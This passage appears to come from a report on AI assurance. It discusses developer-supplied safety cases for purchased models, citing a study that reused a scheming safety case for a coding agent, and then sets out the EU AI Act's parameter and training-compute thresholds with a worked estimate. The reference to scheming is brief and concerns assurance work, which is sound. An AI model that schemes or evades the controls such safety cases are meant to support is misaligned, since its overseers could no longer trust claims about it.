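A company that buys its model may also lack a safety case from the developer to use in its own. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They took Google DeepMind's scheming safety case as a possible component of the firm's own. They found that such component cases would help customers, but that developers of frontier models don't currently provide them. They also raised the possibility that a system's capability grows while a claim about it is still in force.

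The parcel company would be in a similar position. It could count a purchased model's parameters, estimate its depth if the architecture were public, and create its own keys. But it would have to trust the supplier about what was in the training data.

### Parameter counts in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses parameter counts as a sign that a model may be capable. Its preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as showing significant generality. An annex lists the number of parameters among the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The other criteria include the amount of training data and computation, benchmark results and the number of users.

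The Act's numerical threshold for systemic risk is based on computation instead. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use computation to identify general-purpose models, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the amount of computation developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

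Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each training token. If the company trained its 100-million-parameter wrapper on 2 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^21 operations, about 80 times below the lower threshold. It makes sense to combine size and data in one number, since a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. Under the Act's preamble, computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts, so a small student model's total can include some of the computation used to produce its teacher's output.

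Neither threshold certifies that a model lacks a capability. Under the guidelines, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still count as a general-purpose model if it is general enough in practice, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider of a model above 10^25 can argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing such a risk, but it must support that argument, and the Commission can reject it.
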